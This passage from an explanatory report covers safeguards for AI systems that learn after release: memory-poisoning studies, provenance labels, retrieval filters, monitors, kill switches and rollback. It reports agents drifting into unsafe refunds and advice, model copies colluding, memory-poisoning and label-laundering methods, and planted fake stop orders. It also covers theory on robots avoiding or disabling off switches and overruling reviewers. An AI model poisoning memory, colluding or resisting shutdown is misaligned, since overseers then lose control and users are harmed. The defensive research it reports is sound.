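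Testing every update against the original targets limits how far small losses can add up, as does keeping a fixed reference model in training. If each update were instead compared with the previous one and allowed to score half a percentage point lower, twenty updates could all pass and still lower the score by 10 points. With an update every five hours, that would take just over four days.

The plan also sets the pass mark before anyone has seen the results, and an outside regulator has agreed to it. OpenAI had neither safeguard in April 2025, when it weighed its testers' doubts against the A/B results after both had come in. A chatbot developer could set its pass mark in advance without a regulator, by publishing the tests and limits for its next update before training begins.

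Few medical developers have used the option so far. The FDA authorised 168 devices with machine learning in 2024, and only 28 (16.7%) came with such a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. More than half of the 28 were in radiology, where software often has a narrow task and doctors can eventually check whether it was right.

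The European Union may introduce similar plans in its medical device law. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that the cost of a new assessment often leads manufacturers to sell a model that no longer changes, even though a fixed model can lose accuracy as patients and clinical practice change. Advance plans would help only with changes that a manufacturer can foresee when it applies. A company can foresee retraining a lung-scan model on images from new scanners, but predicting what a chatbot will learn from millions of users is much harder. A plan for a chatbot would therefore have to specify what must stay the same, such as how often it encourages a gambler to keep betting.

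## Safeguards for systems that learn by storing memories

A release gate tests new versions of a system, but an agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with software tools) can change its behaviour between versions if it has persistent memory.

An agent that stores memories learns in four steps. It records what it did and how the task turned out, then condenses one or more records into a short lesson. When a new task arrives, it retrieves the few stored items closest in meaning to that task and adds them to the prompt. It then acts on the whole prompt.

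### How a refund becomes a rule

Suppose a customer tells a company's service agent that her new kettle arrived broken. The agent correctly refunds her, and she gives it five stars. It stores the lesson "Refunds make customers happy", which is true but leaves out that the kettle was broken. A week later, another customer complains that his kettle is slow to boil. The agent retrieves the lesson, offers him a refund and gets five stars again. Its memory now records both refunds as successes, because it includes customers' ratings but not the company's losses.

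Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, observed something similar in a simulation. A service agent built on the model Qwen2.5-72B served simulated users for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The researchers found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with high ratings. Ten requests are too few to measure a failure rate precisely, but the logs suggest that a single rewarded mistake can be enough to make an agent less safe.

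The researchers then tested seven models on 40 handwritten cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case combined a history of past actions and ratings with a new request. The models behaved unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average when given the histories, and in none without them. In one medical case, an agent told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply, because reassurance had worked before. The researchers wrote the histories to make a bad shortcut look successful, so the results show that models will follow such histories, but not how often they would arise in practice.

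### Harm without an attacker

An agent can draw a harmful lesson from ordinary work, as in the kettle example, even if every customer is honest. A malicious user can also plant a harmful memory, which is called memory poisoning.

Shao and colleagues also had a coding agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, repair ordinary software for three rounds and extract strategies from the work. They then asked it to write harmful programs. It refused 99.4% of these requests without the strategies in its prompt and 54.4% with them. Successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, the agent neither refused nor succeeded in the remaining 25% of cases, so the fall in refusals overstates the increase in harm.

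An agent can also lose a good habit. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) let models solve mathematics problems directly, for a penalty of 0.2 points, or with a coding tool, for a penalty of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore raises the expected score only if it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than about 42 percentage points on an easy problem, or 10 percentage points on a hard one. The researchers tested the models on hard problems before and after up to five rounds of easy ones, keeping the earlier results in the prompt.

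| Model | Tool use on hard problems, before and after | Accuracy on hard problems, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6%, 47.1% | 32.5%, 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2%, 24.8% | 54.8%, 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B trained with DPO | 59.2%, 28.7% | 62.4%, 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO | 57.3%, 17.2% | 59.2%, 45.2% |

The researchers used two training methods, DPO and GRPO, to encourage proper use of the tool. Both improved accuracy at first, but after five rounds both trained versions did slightly worse than the original. Accuracy moved up and down between rounds, so the small differences at the end mean little. The fall in tool use is clearer. The models had learned to use the tool less on easy problems, which was sensible, but they also used it less on hard ones.

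The same researchers put eight copies of a model in a game where collusion is profitable only if enough copies join in. Every copy could see what the others had done and earned. When two or four colluders were enough, early successes led others to join, and collusion rose over three rounds even among copies trained not to collude. Training before release worked better in a bargaining game, where models trained with DPO to stick to their assigned roles rarely broke them over six rounds, while the untrained version broke them increasingly often.

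In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence that harmless experience can weaken safety. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, memories of harmless web and household tasks, then tested them on harmful requests. The share of these requests that succeeded rose for every model on all three benchmarks, by 6 to 14 percentage points on BrowserART, a test for agents that use a web browser, and by 2 to 12 points on the other two. This is probably because the memories explain how to complete tasks but not when to refuse. GPT-4o became less safe as it retrieved more of these memories.

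Part of this rise occurred because the agents became more competent. Some had previously failed at harmful tasks only because they formatted their output incorrectly, and they learned the right format from the memories. When the researchers examined cases that had turned unsafe, they judged this the main cause in 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, and in at most 17% of the web cases.

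*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. Each of its 48 task sequences starts with ordinary requests that encourage the agent to be faster or more thorough, and ends with tests in which the same habits could do harm. For example, an agent might learn to combine several private records to prepare for a medical appointment, then do the same when an employer asks a question. The researchers ran three models, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and compared each learning agent with a copy that could not update itself.

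The learning agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the twins failed none, but this exaggerates the contrast because the researchers had searched for tests that the twin would pass and the learning agent would fail. Across all the candidate tests the search produced, the learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 (32%) and the twins failed 833 (24%). This is better evidence that learning increases failures, though rates from a search for failures still don't show how often they happen in everyday use. On the 720 tests, the learning agents also completed 47% of tasks, compared with 36% for the twins, so switching off learning would make the assistant less useful.

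The agents that could change how they stored and retrieved memories failed 37% of the 240 tests for that type of learning. Agents that could rewrite their own operating instructions failed 39% of their tests, and those that could write their own tools failed 56%.

### Is it the content or the length?

Memories also make a prompt longer, and long prompts can make models less reliable. To separate the effect of the memories' content from the effect of length, a tester needs a prompt of the same length without the memories. Zhao and colleagues made one by adding descriptive detail to the agent's instructions. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded on BrowserART.

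| Model | No memories | With memories | Same length, no memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length therefore explains little of the increase, and the household test gave a similar result. The control is imperfect because longer instructions may affect a model differently from a longer list of past tasks. Unrelated memories of the same length and format would have been a better control.

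The other studies separate the effects less cleanly. Shao and colleagues compared agents with and without memories, so a longer prompt could account for some of their coding result, but it does not easily explain why the service agent changed soon after one rewarded refund. Das and colleagues' twins show the total effect of learning, including any effect of added text.

The history grew in every version of Han, Xiong and colleagues' collusion game, but when success required six or eight colluders, early failures drove collusion down, often almost to zero. If the history's length caused the changes in collusion, collusion should have moved in the same direction in every version. The researchers did not design the game as a control for length, however, and their mathematics test has no similar contrast.

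### Approval before a memory is written

The earliest safeguard keeps a new memory out of the store until a person or a program approves it. Automatic approval requires few resources but does little to stop plainly worded lies. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested Aegis, an open-source memory system developed by the author's own company. The simulated attacker could add text only through an untrusted channel, such as a web page that the agent reads. It added false statements in everyday language, such as how many playlists the user had. These made up 1.2% of the stored material and reduced the accuracy of the agent's answers from 85% to 30%.

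Aegis screened all 360 false statements and refused none. In a separate test it caught 83% of hidden instructions, because commands addressed to a model stand out in ordinary text in a way that a wrong number does not. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) likewise finds that defences against hidden instructions fail when poisoned memories resemble valid facts or past experiences, although its tests used only one model. Karunanidhi's results are more credible because they are a developer's own account of a released product failing, but they come from a planned test, not an attack on real users.

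Screening has only small drawbacks when nobody is attacking the system. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested several defences on five long, harmless conversations. A language model that checked each message before storage blocked three of 750 messages, the same three in each of three runs. The check increased token use by 1.5% and caused no detectable loss of accuracy.

People can catch some lies that software misses. It makes sense to ask users before storing a fact about them, since they know, for example, how many playlists they have. Approval is less useful against overgeneralisation, because the kettle lesson is true and a busy reviewer would probably accept it. Das and colleagues found that harmful changes to an agent's operating instructions often used words such as "always" or "default". A reviewer could therefore require every lesson to state when it applies, as in "Refund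 customers whose goods arrive broken".

None of the four studies of learning agents tested human approval. Like reading conversations before a release, it would be limited by a shortage of reviewers' time.

A developer can also change the mix of experiences that the agent stores. Zhao and colleagues added 50 harmful tasks to an agent's harmless ones. When the agent stored its refusals of these tasks, its safety declined much less, but it also started to refuse harmless requests and completed fewer of them. When it stored only successful attempts at the harmful tasks, it became steadily less safe.

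### Labels that record the source

An agent that summarizes a conversation often loses track of who said what. If the agent reads on a web page that the user lives in Seattle, it may store "The user lives in Seattle" as if the user had said so. It may then change the user's profile without permission. Storing each memory with a source label lets the agent use a claim from a web page as background without acting on it as an instruction.

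*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user stated a fact or preference. In the other, the same claim came from a source that could not decide for the user, such as a tool or the assistant itself. The study combined seven ways of writing memories with seven models, and 48 of the 49 combinations stored at least some unauthorised claims as if they had the user's authority. The remaining combination stored none of the unauthorised claims. On average, the systems dropped 74% of these claims, but they gave about two thirds of the ones they kept more authority than the source justified.

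The researchers then gave the seven models prepared memories and measured how often they took the action that a memory suggested.

| What the model received | Unauthorised actions taken | Authorised tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claim without its source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim without its source, plus a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Claim with its source mentioned in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
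| Claim without its source in the text, plus a correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Claim with its source in the text, plus a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

The general warning made the models less willing to act on any memory, authorised or not. Labels let them distinguish between the two, though not equally well for every model. GPT-5.4 mini still took 33% of the unauthorised actions when it had a correct label but no source in the text.

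In a test of a complete system, a model had to work out the labels itself. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, while the share of authorised tasks completed stayed at about 40%. This is strong evidence for labels, though zero cases in 350 is compatible with a true rate of almost 1%. The researchers also chose the models that had performed best in earlier tests, so other combinations of models may do worse.

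Labels only protect against claims from the wrong source, so bad claims from an authorised source still get through. Zhan and colleagues' rules treat anything the user says directly as authorised, including a malicious user's lie. The rules would not have helped the refund agent either, because its high ratings really did come from customers.

An attacker may also try to change the label. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) argues that a system can't rely on labels inferred from a memory's content or from the records behind it, because an attacker can manipulate both. Karunanidhi describes how an attacker could get the agent to summarise a claim, have a trusted tool repeat it or invent support for it elsewhere. The remedy is to set the label when the text first arrives and keep it unchanged through every later summary. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*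 (2026) proposes a similar design, which takes the label from the platform's own records and checks it again before any risky action.

### Separation between users

If the system stores each user's memories separately and retrieves them only for that user, someone who poisons their own memory can't directly affect anyone else. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes access controls based on who is asking, in addition to checks on content. The benefit follows from the design if the separation has no gaps, but none of the four studies measured it.

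The drawback is that the agent can't use what it learns from one user to help another. A service agent that keeps each customer's memories separate would have to rediscover thousands of times that a certain kettle has a faulty switch. A company could keep customers' personal details separate and share only lessons that staff have approved. This would limit the damage a single customer could do, but it brings back the difficulty of recognising a lesson that is true but too general.

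The collusion game had no separation between agents. All eight read a shared history, and a strategy that worked for a few soon spread to the others. The researchers did not run a version with private histories, so the results don't measure how much separation would have helped.

Separating users' memories also doesn't prevent harm within one person's memory. The assistant in Das and colleagues' tests served a single fictional user but still carried information and permissions into situations where they did not belong. A personal assistant may therefore need separate stores for work, health and family matters. But an appointment can involve all three, and strict separation would make the assistant worse at arranging it.

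### Expiry and revocation

A memory with an expiry date stops being valid after a set time. Revocation instead marks a memory as invalid when something replaces it, such as a new company policy. Many systems keep the old record so that staff can check what was in the agent's memory at a given time. This is reasonable as long as the agent no longer acts on that record.

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems that developers use to build agents. They stored an old rule and its replacement in each system. In one case, the old rule allowed a single reviewer to approve a software release and the new one prohibited this. They then asked an ordinary question about the subject of the rules and passed the retrieved memories to nine models. No system enforced the old rule's revocation in every case.

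Graphiti returned both the old and new rules by default, and mem0 did so when the researchers changed one retrieval setting. In every scenario, both systems ranked the old rule above the new one, and agents took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. With its default setting, mem0 did not return the old rule if the researchers had entered its expiry date directly. When they supplied the change as ordinary text, mem0 added the new rule without marking the old one as invalid. Expiry dates therefore help only if the system sets them and the retrieval software enforces them.

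Shen and colleagues built a guard that checks every stored memory before it reaches the agent. It withholds memories that the system has marked as revoked or that conflict with their replacements. The guard worked when the system exposed a memory's status or when the old and new memories gave incompatible values. Zep, one of the five systems, marks old memories internally but does not show the mark to applications, so there the guard can only detect an old memory if it visibly contradicts its replacement.

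Expiry by date can come too late. The refund agent became unsafe within ten rounds of a rewarded mistake, so a one-month limit could leave plenty of time for damage. A very short limit would also remove useful memories, forcing users to repeat themselves. It makes more sense to set short limits for untested lessons and longer ones for stable facts, such as a user's allergy.

### Checks at retrieval

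A check made when the agent retrieves a memory can consider the current task, which nobody knew when the agent stored it. Shao and colleagues tried the simplest version, telling the agent to treat memories as references and make its own decision. In the 40 handwritten cases, unsafe behaviour fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. The coding agent's refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%, and successful attacks fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. The instruction is very easy to add, so it is worth including, but it is clearly not enough. Retrieving fewer memories may also help, given Zhao and colleagues' results, though the agent then has less experience to draw on.

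Another method ranks memories from trusted sources above those from untrusted ones. Aegis calculates a score from each memory's similarity to the question and the trust in its source. With the original settings, an untrusted memory could outrank a trusted one if its similarity score was more than 0.175 higher. The false statements in Karunanidhi's test gained 0.32 in similarity by imitating the wording of the question, so the defence had no detectable effect.

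Increasing the penalty to 0.245 created a different problem. Similarity could contribute at most 0.45 to the score, so an untrusted memory needed a similarity lead of about 0.54, more than half the available range, to outrank a trusted one. The larger penalty worked when the useful information came from trusted sources, and raised accuracy from 32% to 70% in a test where most of the untrusted material was harmless. When the correct answers came from untrusted sources, none ranked high enough to be retrieved, and accuracy fell to 4%. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many of the results can be untrusted memories, which would still leave some room for them, but has not built this.

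A language model can also judge each retrieved memory before the agent sees it. In Bhowmik's test on harmless conversations, this check removed 2.2% of the memories it judged, but because each question drew on ten memories, 14.9% of questions lost at least one. In a blind audit of 50 removed memories, 48 had nothing in their content to justify removal. Accuracy did not measurably change, although the margin of error allows for a loss of up to 2.6 percentage points. The check increased token use by 3%. The test included no attacks, so it did not measure whether the check stops them.

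*SMSR* (2026) gives a proof that a fixed filter cannot guarantee protection at retrieval if it uses only the question and the content of a memory. The proof assumes an attacker with no limit on how well they can adapt or write fluent text that resembles any question. A real attacker may be weaker, so such a filter can still be useful. But a developer who wants a guarantee also has to record where each memory came from when the agent writes it.

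The last chance to check an agent comes after it retrieves memories and before its answer or action takes effect. Das and colleagues monitored Kimi K2.5's written reasoning for warning signs such as unsupported claims or ignored limits. The monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught 89% of harmful outputs from agents that had changed their memory, but only 55% from agents that had changed their tools, because a harmful tool can run without any sign of danger in the reasoning.

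About 40% of the outputs in that test were harmful. If only 1% were harmful in ordinary use and the monitor performed equally well, it would raise about 14 false alarms for each harmful output it caught. A developer could therefore reserve the monitor for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending money or private records.

### Restoring an earlier memory

If a harmful memory gets through, staff can replace the whole store with an earlier snapshot, without restoring a model checkpoint. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* recommends taking regular snapshots and logging everything the system writes. The log can show what has changed since a snapshot was taken.

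The refund agent would be a good candidate for repair because staff could restore its memory from round 50, before the rewarded mistake, and lose at most the lessons from the rounds since. With a complete log, they could instead remove only the mistaken refund and every lesson that depended on it. Deleting just the original record would not be enough, because the agent may already have condensed it into a general lesson or copied it into another agent's memory. The four studies did not test any of these repairs, so there is no measured success rate to compare with the results for labels.

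Gradual harm from ordinary tasks is harder to undo by restoring an earlier memory. In Zhao and colleagues' tests of agents that kept adding memories, safety fell early and did not recover, although every stored task was harmless. Such an agent may have no earlier state in which it was both experienced and safe. Restoring a nearly empty memory would bring back the agent's original caution but erase most of what it had learned, and the decline could begin again with the next ordinary tasks.

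## Kill switches, rollback and removing what was learned

Restoring an agent's stored memory does not fix a fault in its weights. Staff who discover such a fault have to limit the harm first, often before they know exactly what went wrong, and then remove the cause. People use "kill switch" for four different actions that staff might take.

| Action | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
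| Stop answering | Replies to users | The learned fault, and any training that runs separately |
| Stop acting | Use of tools, such as sending emails or making payments | Harmful replies, and learning |
| Stop learning | Updates to the weights and additions to memory | The fault, still in use |
| Return to an earlier state | Use of everything learned since then | Harm already done, and the bad data |

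Taking a chatbot offline stops its answers but doesn't remove the fault it learned. When staff bring it back, it has the same weights as before, unless a separate training job kept running on conversations the system had already recorded. In that case, it may come back worse.

Freezing a chatbot's learning leaves in place any harmful behavior it has already learned. In the earlier example of drift, where 30% of the training examples were harmful, the share of harmful answers reached 10.3% after four updates. If the developer froze the chatbot then, about one answer in ten would stay harmful for as long as people used it. The freeze would also prevent the chatbot from recovering through further training. If all later examples were clean, the share would fall below 1% after 23 more updates, though few developers could be sure of having only clean examples during an attack.

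Stopping an agent can itself cause harm. An agent that has cancelled a customer's flight but not yet booked the replacement should finish or undo the change before it stops. Orseau and Armstrong allow for this in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) by treating a stop as a switch to a second, simpler way of behaving. For instance, a robot at the edge of a cliff might step back before standing still.

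Stopping the learning is the easiest of the four actions to justify on weak evidence, because users hardly notice it and staff can still train on the day's feedback later if the alarm was false. Staff should save a copy of the faulty system before restoring anything, since they will need it to find out what happened.

### Manual and automatic triggers

A person can operate a kill switch, or software can trigger it when a measurement crosses a limit. A person judges context better, but has to notice the problem and may then need to find someone with the authority to act.

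Tay's totals give an idea of how much this delay matters. It posted about 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, or 100 a minute. Even a rather slow stop at 10 minutes would have allowed only about 1,000 tweets and prevented 99% of the total, while a stop after an hour would have allowed about 6,000. Microsoft never published the share that was abusive, so these figures can't be converted into an amount of harm.

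An automatic trigger could act within a minute, but it will sometimes be wrong. If software checks a chatbot's replies every ten minutes and wrongly finds a problem in 1% of its 144 daily checks, it would shut down a healthy service about ten times a week. Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce this to about once in 70 days if false alarms are unrelated, but would add ten minutes of delay, or another 1,000 tweets at Tay's pace. False alarms are probably related, however, because a news story about a massacre can fill conversations with violent language for hours. A sensible compromise would be to stop the learning after one alarm but require stronger evidence before stopping the replies.

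An automatic trigger also gives users a way to take the service down. If a chatbot shuts itself off after 20 abusive replies in ten minutes, a few people who can get it to repeat insults could shut it down every time it came back. Counting each account only once would force them to use 20 accounts. The developer could also block the accounts involved and keep the service running for everyone else, but that would not help if the abuse had already changed weights that all users share.

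To tell these cases apart, the developer can regularly put its own neutral questions to the system in new conversations and base the trigger on the answers. Attackers can't make those answers worse without changing the system itself. But this trigger would miss a failure like Grok's, which depended on what other people had written in the thread, so it should supplement a check on ordinary replies.

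Agents that read stop requests as text may also obey false ones. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) planted a false emergency stop order in files and database results that agents read during programming tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 runs, Grok 4.6 in 15 and Qwen 3.8 27B in none. Anyone who can edit a file these agents read could therefore stop some of them. The researchers gave agents a tool for checking a stop request's digital signature in their main experiments but not in this test, so these results don't measure how well signatures would fix the weakness. A control that cuts off the agent's tools from outside avoids the problem because it doesn't rely on the model to interpret a request.

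### How a system can learn from being stopped

If a system learns from rewards, interrupting it can change what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which is the more important job. Half the time the robot goes outside, it rains, and a person shuts it down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. If we ignore the time a trip takes, going outside is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Another robot might learn to disable its off switch.

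Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if interruptions have no lasting effect on what it learns. It should eventually choose its actions as if nobody would interrupt it again, so that it neither avoids the kill switch nor tries to trigger it.

Whether a system has this property depends partly on its learning method. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both estimate the value of each action in each situation. After every step, they move the old estimate part of the way towards a new figure:

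Q-learning: reward + *g* × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: reward + *g* × (value of the next action actually taken)

The number *g*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Orseau and Armstrong's proof uses *g* = 0.5 and a choice between two courses of action. One earns 1 at every step but leads to a place where people can interrupt the system. The other earns 0.9 at every step and avoids that place. Without interruptions, the first is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2, and the second is worth 1.8. If interruptions force the system, at least half the time, to take an action worth nothing, the first is worth less than 1.75, which is below the second's 1.8.

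Sarsa includes the forced actions in its estimates, so it learns to take the second course, which avoids the place where people can stop it. Q-learning calculates its estimates as if the best next action will follow, even when the system is forced to do something else, so its estimate still approaches 2 and it keeps taking the first course. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change makes Sarsa safe as well. After an interruption, the update uses an action the system would have chosen itself instead of the forced one.

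Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted episodes instead is likely to introduce a bias too. Cursor had a similar problem when it discarded Composer's invalid commands.

The proofs for both methods require a finite number of situations, all of which the system can reach, and enough exploration to try every action repeatedly. The interruption must also appear in the training data as a forced action. If the robot instead records it as a bad result of its own decision to go outside, Q-learning too will learn to avoid being interrupted.

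A stranger condition is that the switch must sometimes fail at first. Otherwise, the system might never explore what lies beyond the point where people stop it. The proofs therefore assume that the chance of a press working rises gradually towards 100%. Under one permitted schedule, a press would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. Holding the button down would soon work, because the switch gets another chance at each step, but a developer would be unlikely to accept even a short delay for a machine that can injure people.

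Many current systems learn by other methods. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) provides a small test in which the shortest path leads through a corridor where people often interrupt the agent. The agent can take a longer path to a button that disables the interruptions, but a safely interruptible agent should ignore it. The paper classes both Sarsa and policy-gradient methods as unsafe unless modified. Policy-gradient methods make actions more likely when they have led to high rewards, and they include GRPO, which researchers used to train some of the tool-using models described earlier. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every learning method has an easy fix.

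The theory of safe interruptibility also assumes that the reward is correct, which limits its use for a chatbot that learns from ratings. People usually stop a system because it is doing something wrong, and a faulty reward is often the reason. Safe interruptibility keeps the switch usable, but somebody still has to correct the reward. Otherwise, a chatbot that earned its thumbs-up ratings by flattery would go back to flattering people after each interruption.

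### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from the opposite idea, that a system should learn something from being switched off. In the paper's model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once and bypass the switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0, and the action is worth *U*, which the human knows and the robot doesn't.

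Suppose the robot estimates a 70% chance that the action is worth +4 to the human and a 30% chance that it is worth −6. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1 on average. If the robot waits, a human who always decides correctly will allow the good action and prevent the bad one. Waiting is therefore worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 on average, so the robot does better by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a fully rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the robot believes about *U*, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

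The result is less reassuring when people make mistakes. If the human in this example makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth

2.8(1 − e) − 1.8e = 2.8 − 4.6e

This is more than 1 only if *e* is below about 39%. The limit falls to about 7% if the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, and to zero if it is certain. OpenAI's comparison of people with an automatic grader suggested that people misjudge roughly 15% to 25% of factual claims, so a confident robot might well conclude that it should ignore a careful reviewer.

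Sometimes it would be right to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and point out that it would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch. They assume more realistic humans than the example does, who mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, its incentive to wait is

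s² × (how sharply approval rises with *U*) − |m| × (chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the human's ability to tell good actions from bad ones. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random.

In the researchers' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it safer to switch off but less useful, and it lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from.

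The model covers a single decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and calls the original bell curve and error model typically unrealistic. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when people are not fully rational, the robot will keep its switch only if it is uncertain, though in that model uncertainty does not guarantee that the robot will wait.

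Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, raises the more serious objection that the argument depends on the robot's model of human values being programmed correctly. In his example, one robot in ten has a sign error, and two situations are equally likely. In the first, a certain action would make the human lose 50, but the faulty robot sees it as a gain of 54. In the second, the action gains 2, and the robot values it correctly. The safe alternative is worth only 1. The robot treats a shutdown order as evidence about which situation it is in, but it ignores the order because the action looks better in both. The loss of 50 happens in 5% of cases, which makes the average loss across all cases 2.5, more than the human can gain from the robots that work.

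Carey then considers a robot with a hard-coded rule to shut down when told to. The human can now get an average value of 0.9, because the 90% of robots that work produce a value of 1 and the faulty ones produce 0. But the rule fails if the robot can avoid the place where the button works. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't solve this. If the reward is large, working robots shut down too. If it exactly offsets what the robot loses by shutting down, the robot's decision depends on incidental details, such as whether avoiding the button saves a little energy.

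He concludes that a shutdown system should depend on as little as possible, such as one small module that engineers have verified. This is convincing because a kill switch is mainly for emergencies in which other parts of the system have failed. The theory of uncertainty is more useful for designing an agent that accepts correction in ordinary work. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a rival proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that needs no uncertainty about human wishes. The agent would have no preference between courses of events of different lengths, and so no reason to prolong its own operation. In tests, most recently by Biyani and colleagues, language models usually but not always complied with genuine shutdown requests.

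### Returning to a clean checkpoint

Rollback can remove a fault that nobody understands, as long as a checkpoint from before the fault still exists. Staff need to know when the fault started, but not which examples caused it.

Developers also need earlier versions of everything else that affects the system's behaviour. For a chatbot, this includes the system prompt, stored memories, filters and any preference model used in training. If attackers have poisoned the preference model and staff restore only the chatbot, the next training run will reintroduce the fault. Developers should therefore save these parts together, and record the date and source account of every training example.

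Tests can easily miss a backdoor, so a checkpoint's date is better evidence that it is clean than a passed test. A checkpoint saved before the first bad example arrived can't have learned from it, though an investigation may later find that the attack began earlier than staff believed.

Suppose a chatbot updates once a day and its developer keeps seven days of checkpoints. If staff discover that poisoning began 10 days ago, they have no clean checkpoint left, because even the oldest has been through three poisoned updates. With the figures from the drift example, rolling back to that checkpoint would reduce the share of harmful answers from 19.5% to 8.1%.

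The rollback may not remove a backdoor. If the attacker supplied 100 poisoned examples a day, the oldest checkpoint has already learned from three days of them, or 300 examples. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in their models with only 250 poisoned documents, although in a different kind of training.

Staff could then repair the model in two ways, both slow. They could restore the oldest checkpoint and train it on clean data. In the drift example, 20 daily updates would bring harmful answers below 1%, but a backdoor might survive them. Or they could go back to the last major release, if the developer archived it separately, and repeat the training since then without the data from the past 10 days. That would remove everything the model learned from the attack, but also everything it learned from honest feedback in the same period. Until the repair is ready, they could keep the chatbot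 offline or let it answer only low-risk questions.

Storing checkpoints at increasing intervals would have prevented the problem. A developer could keep daily copies for a week, weekly copies for eight weeks and monthly copies for a year, 27 in all. In this case, the newest clean copy would be at most 17 days old. At two bytes per weight, 27 copies of a model with 100 billion weights take up 5.4 terabytes, and storing them is a small expense for a company that can train such a model.

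The checkpoint schedule should depend on how long a fault might go unnoticed. Seven checkpoints cover a week if the system updates daily, but only about a day and a half if it updates every five hours.

If a test can detect the fault, staff can find the checkpoint where it first appeared without testing every one. They test the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half must contain the change, and so on. Six tests are enough for 60 checkpoints. This works only if the fault persists once it appears. If the model drifted gradually, staff also have to decide how much harm counts as a fault.

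Rollback also brings back old problems, because the restored version lacks any fixes made since. Switching versions takes time too. OpenAI needed around 24 hours to restore GPT-4o.

### Retraining without the bad data

Rollback removes useful learning as well as harmful learning, so the developer will usually want to retrain the restored system on the recent data that is sound. Retraining a large model from scratch can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026). A developer with a clean checkpoint has to repeat only the updates made since the attack began.

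The main difficulty is finding all the bad examples. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) corrupted 1% of the training images in several datasets, then retrained the models from scratch without the corrupted images they had identified. Retraining did not remove the damage even when they had identified 80% of them. In CIFAR-10, 1% is 500 images, so the new model would still have trained on 100 corrupted ones and learned the same fault.

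This suggests that cleaning the data with a filter may not be enough. In the SafetyMix tests, the combined filter caught 83% of bad examples from trolls who flipped labels, hardly more than the share that proved insufficient here. Discarding everything from the period of the attack is safer, because the developer doesn't have to recognise individual bad examples. A less wasteful option would be to keep data only from accounts with a long and reliable record before the attack, though an attacker may have taken over some of those.

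### Machine unlearning

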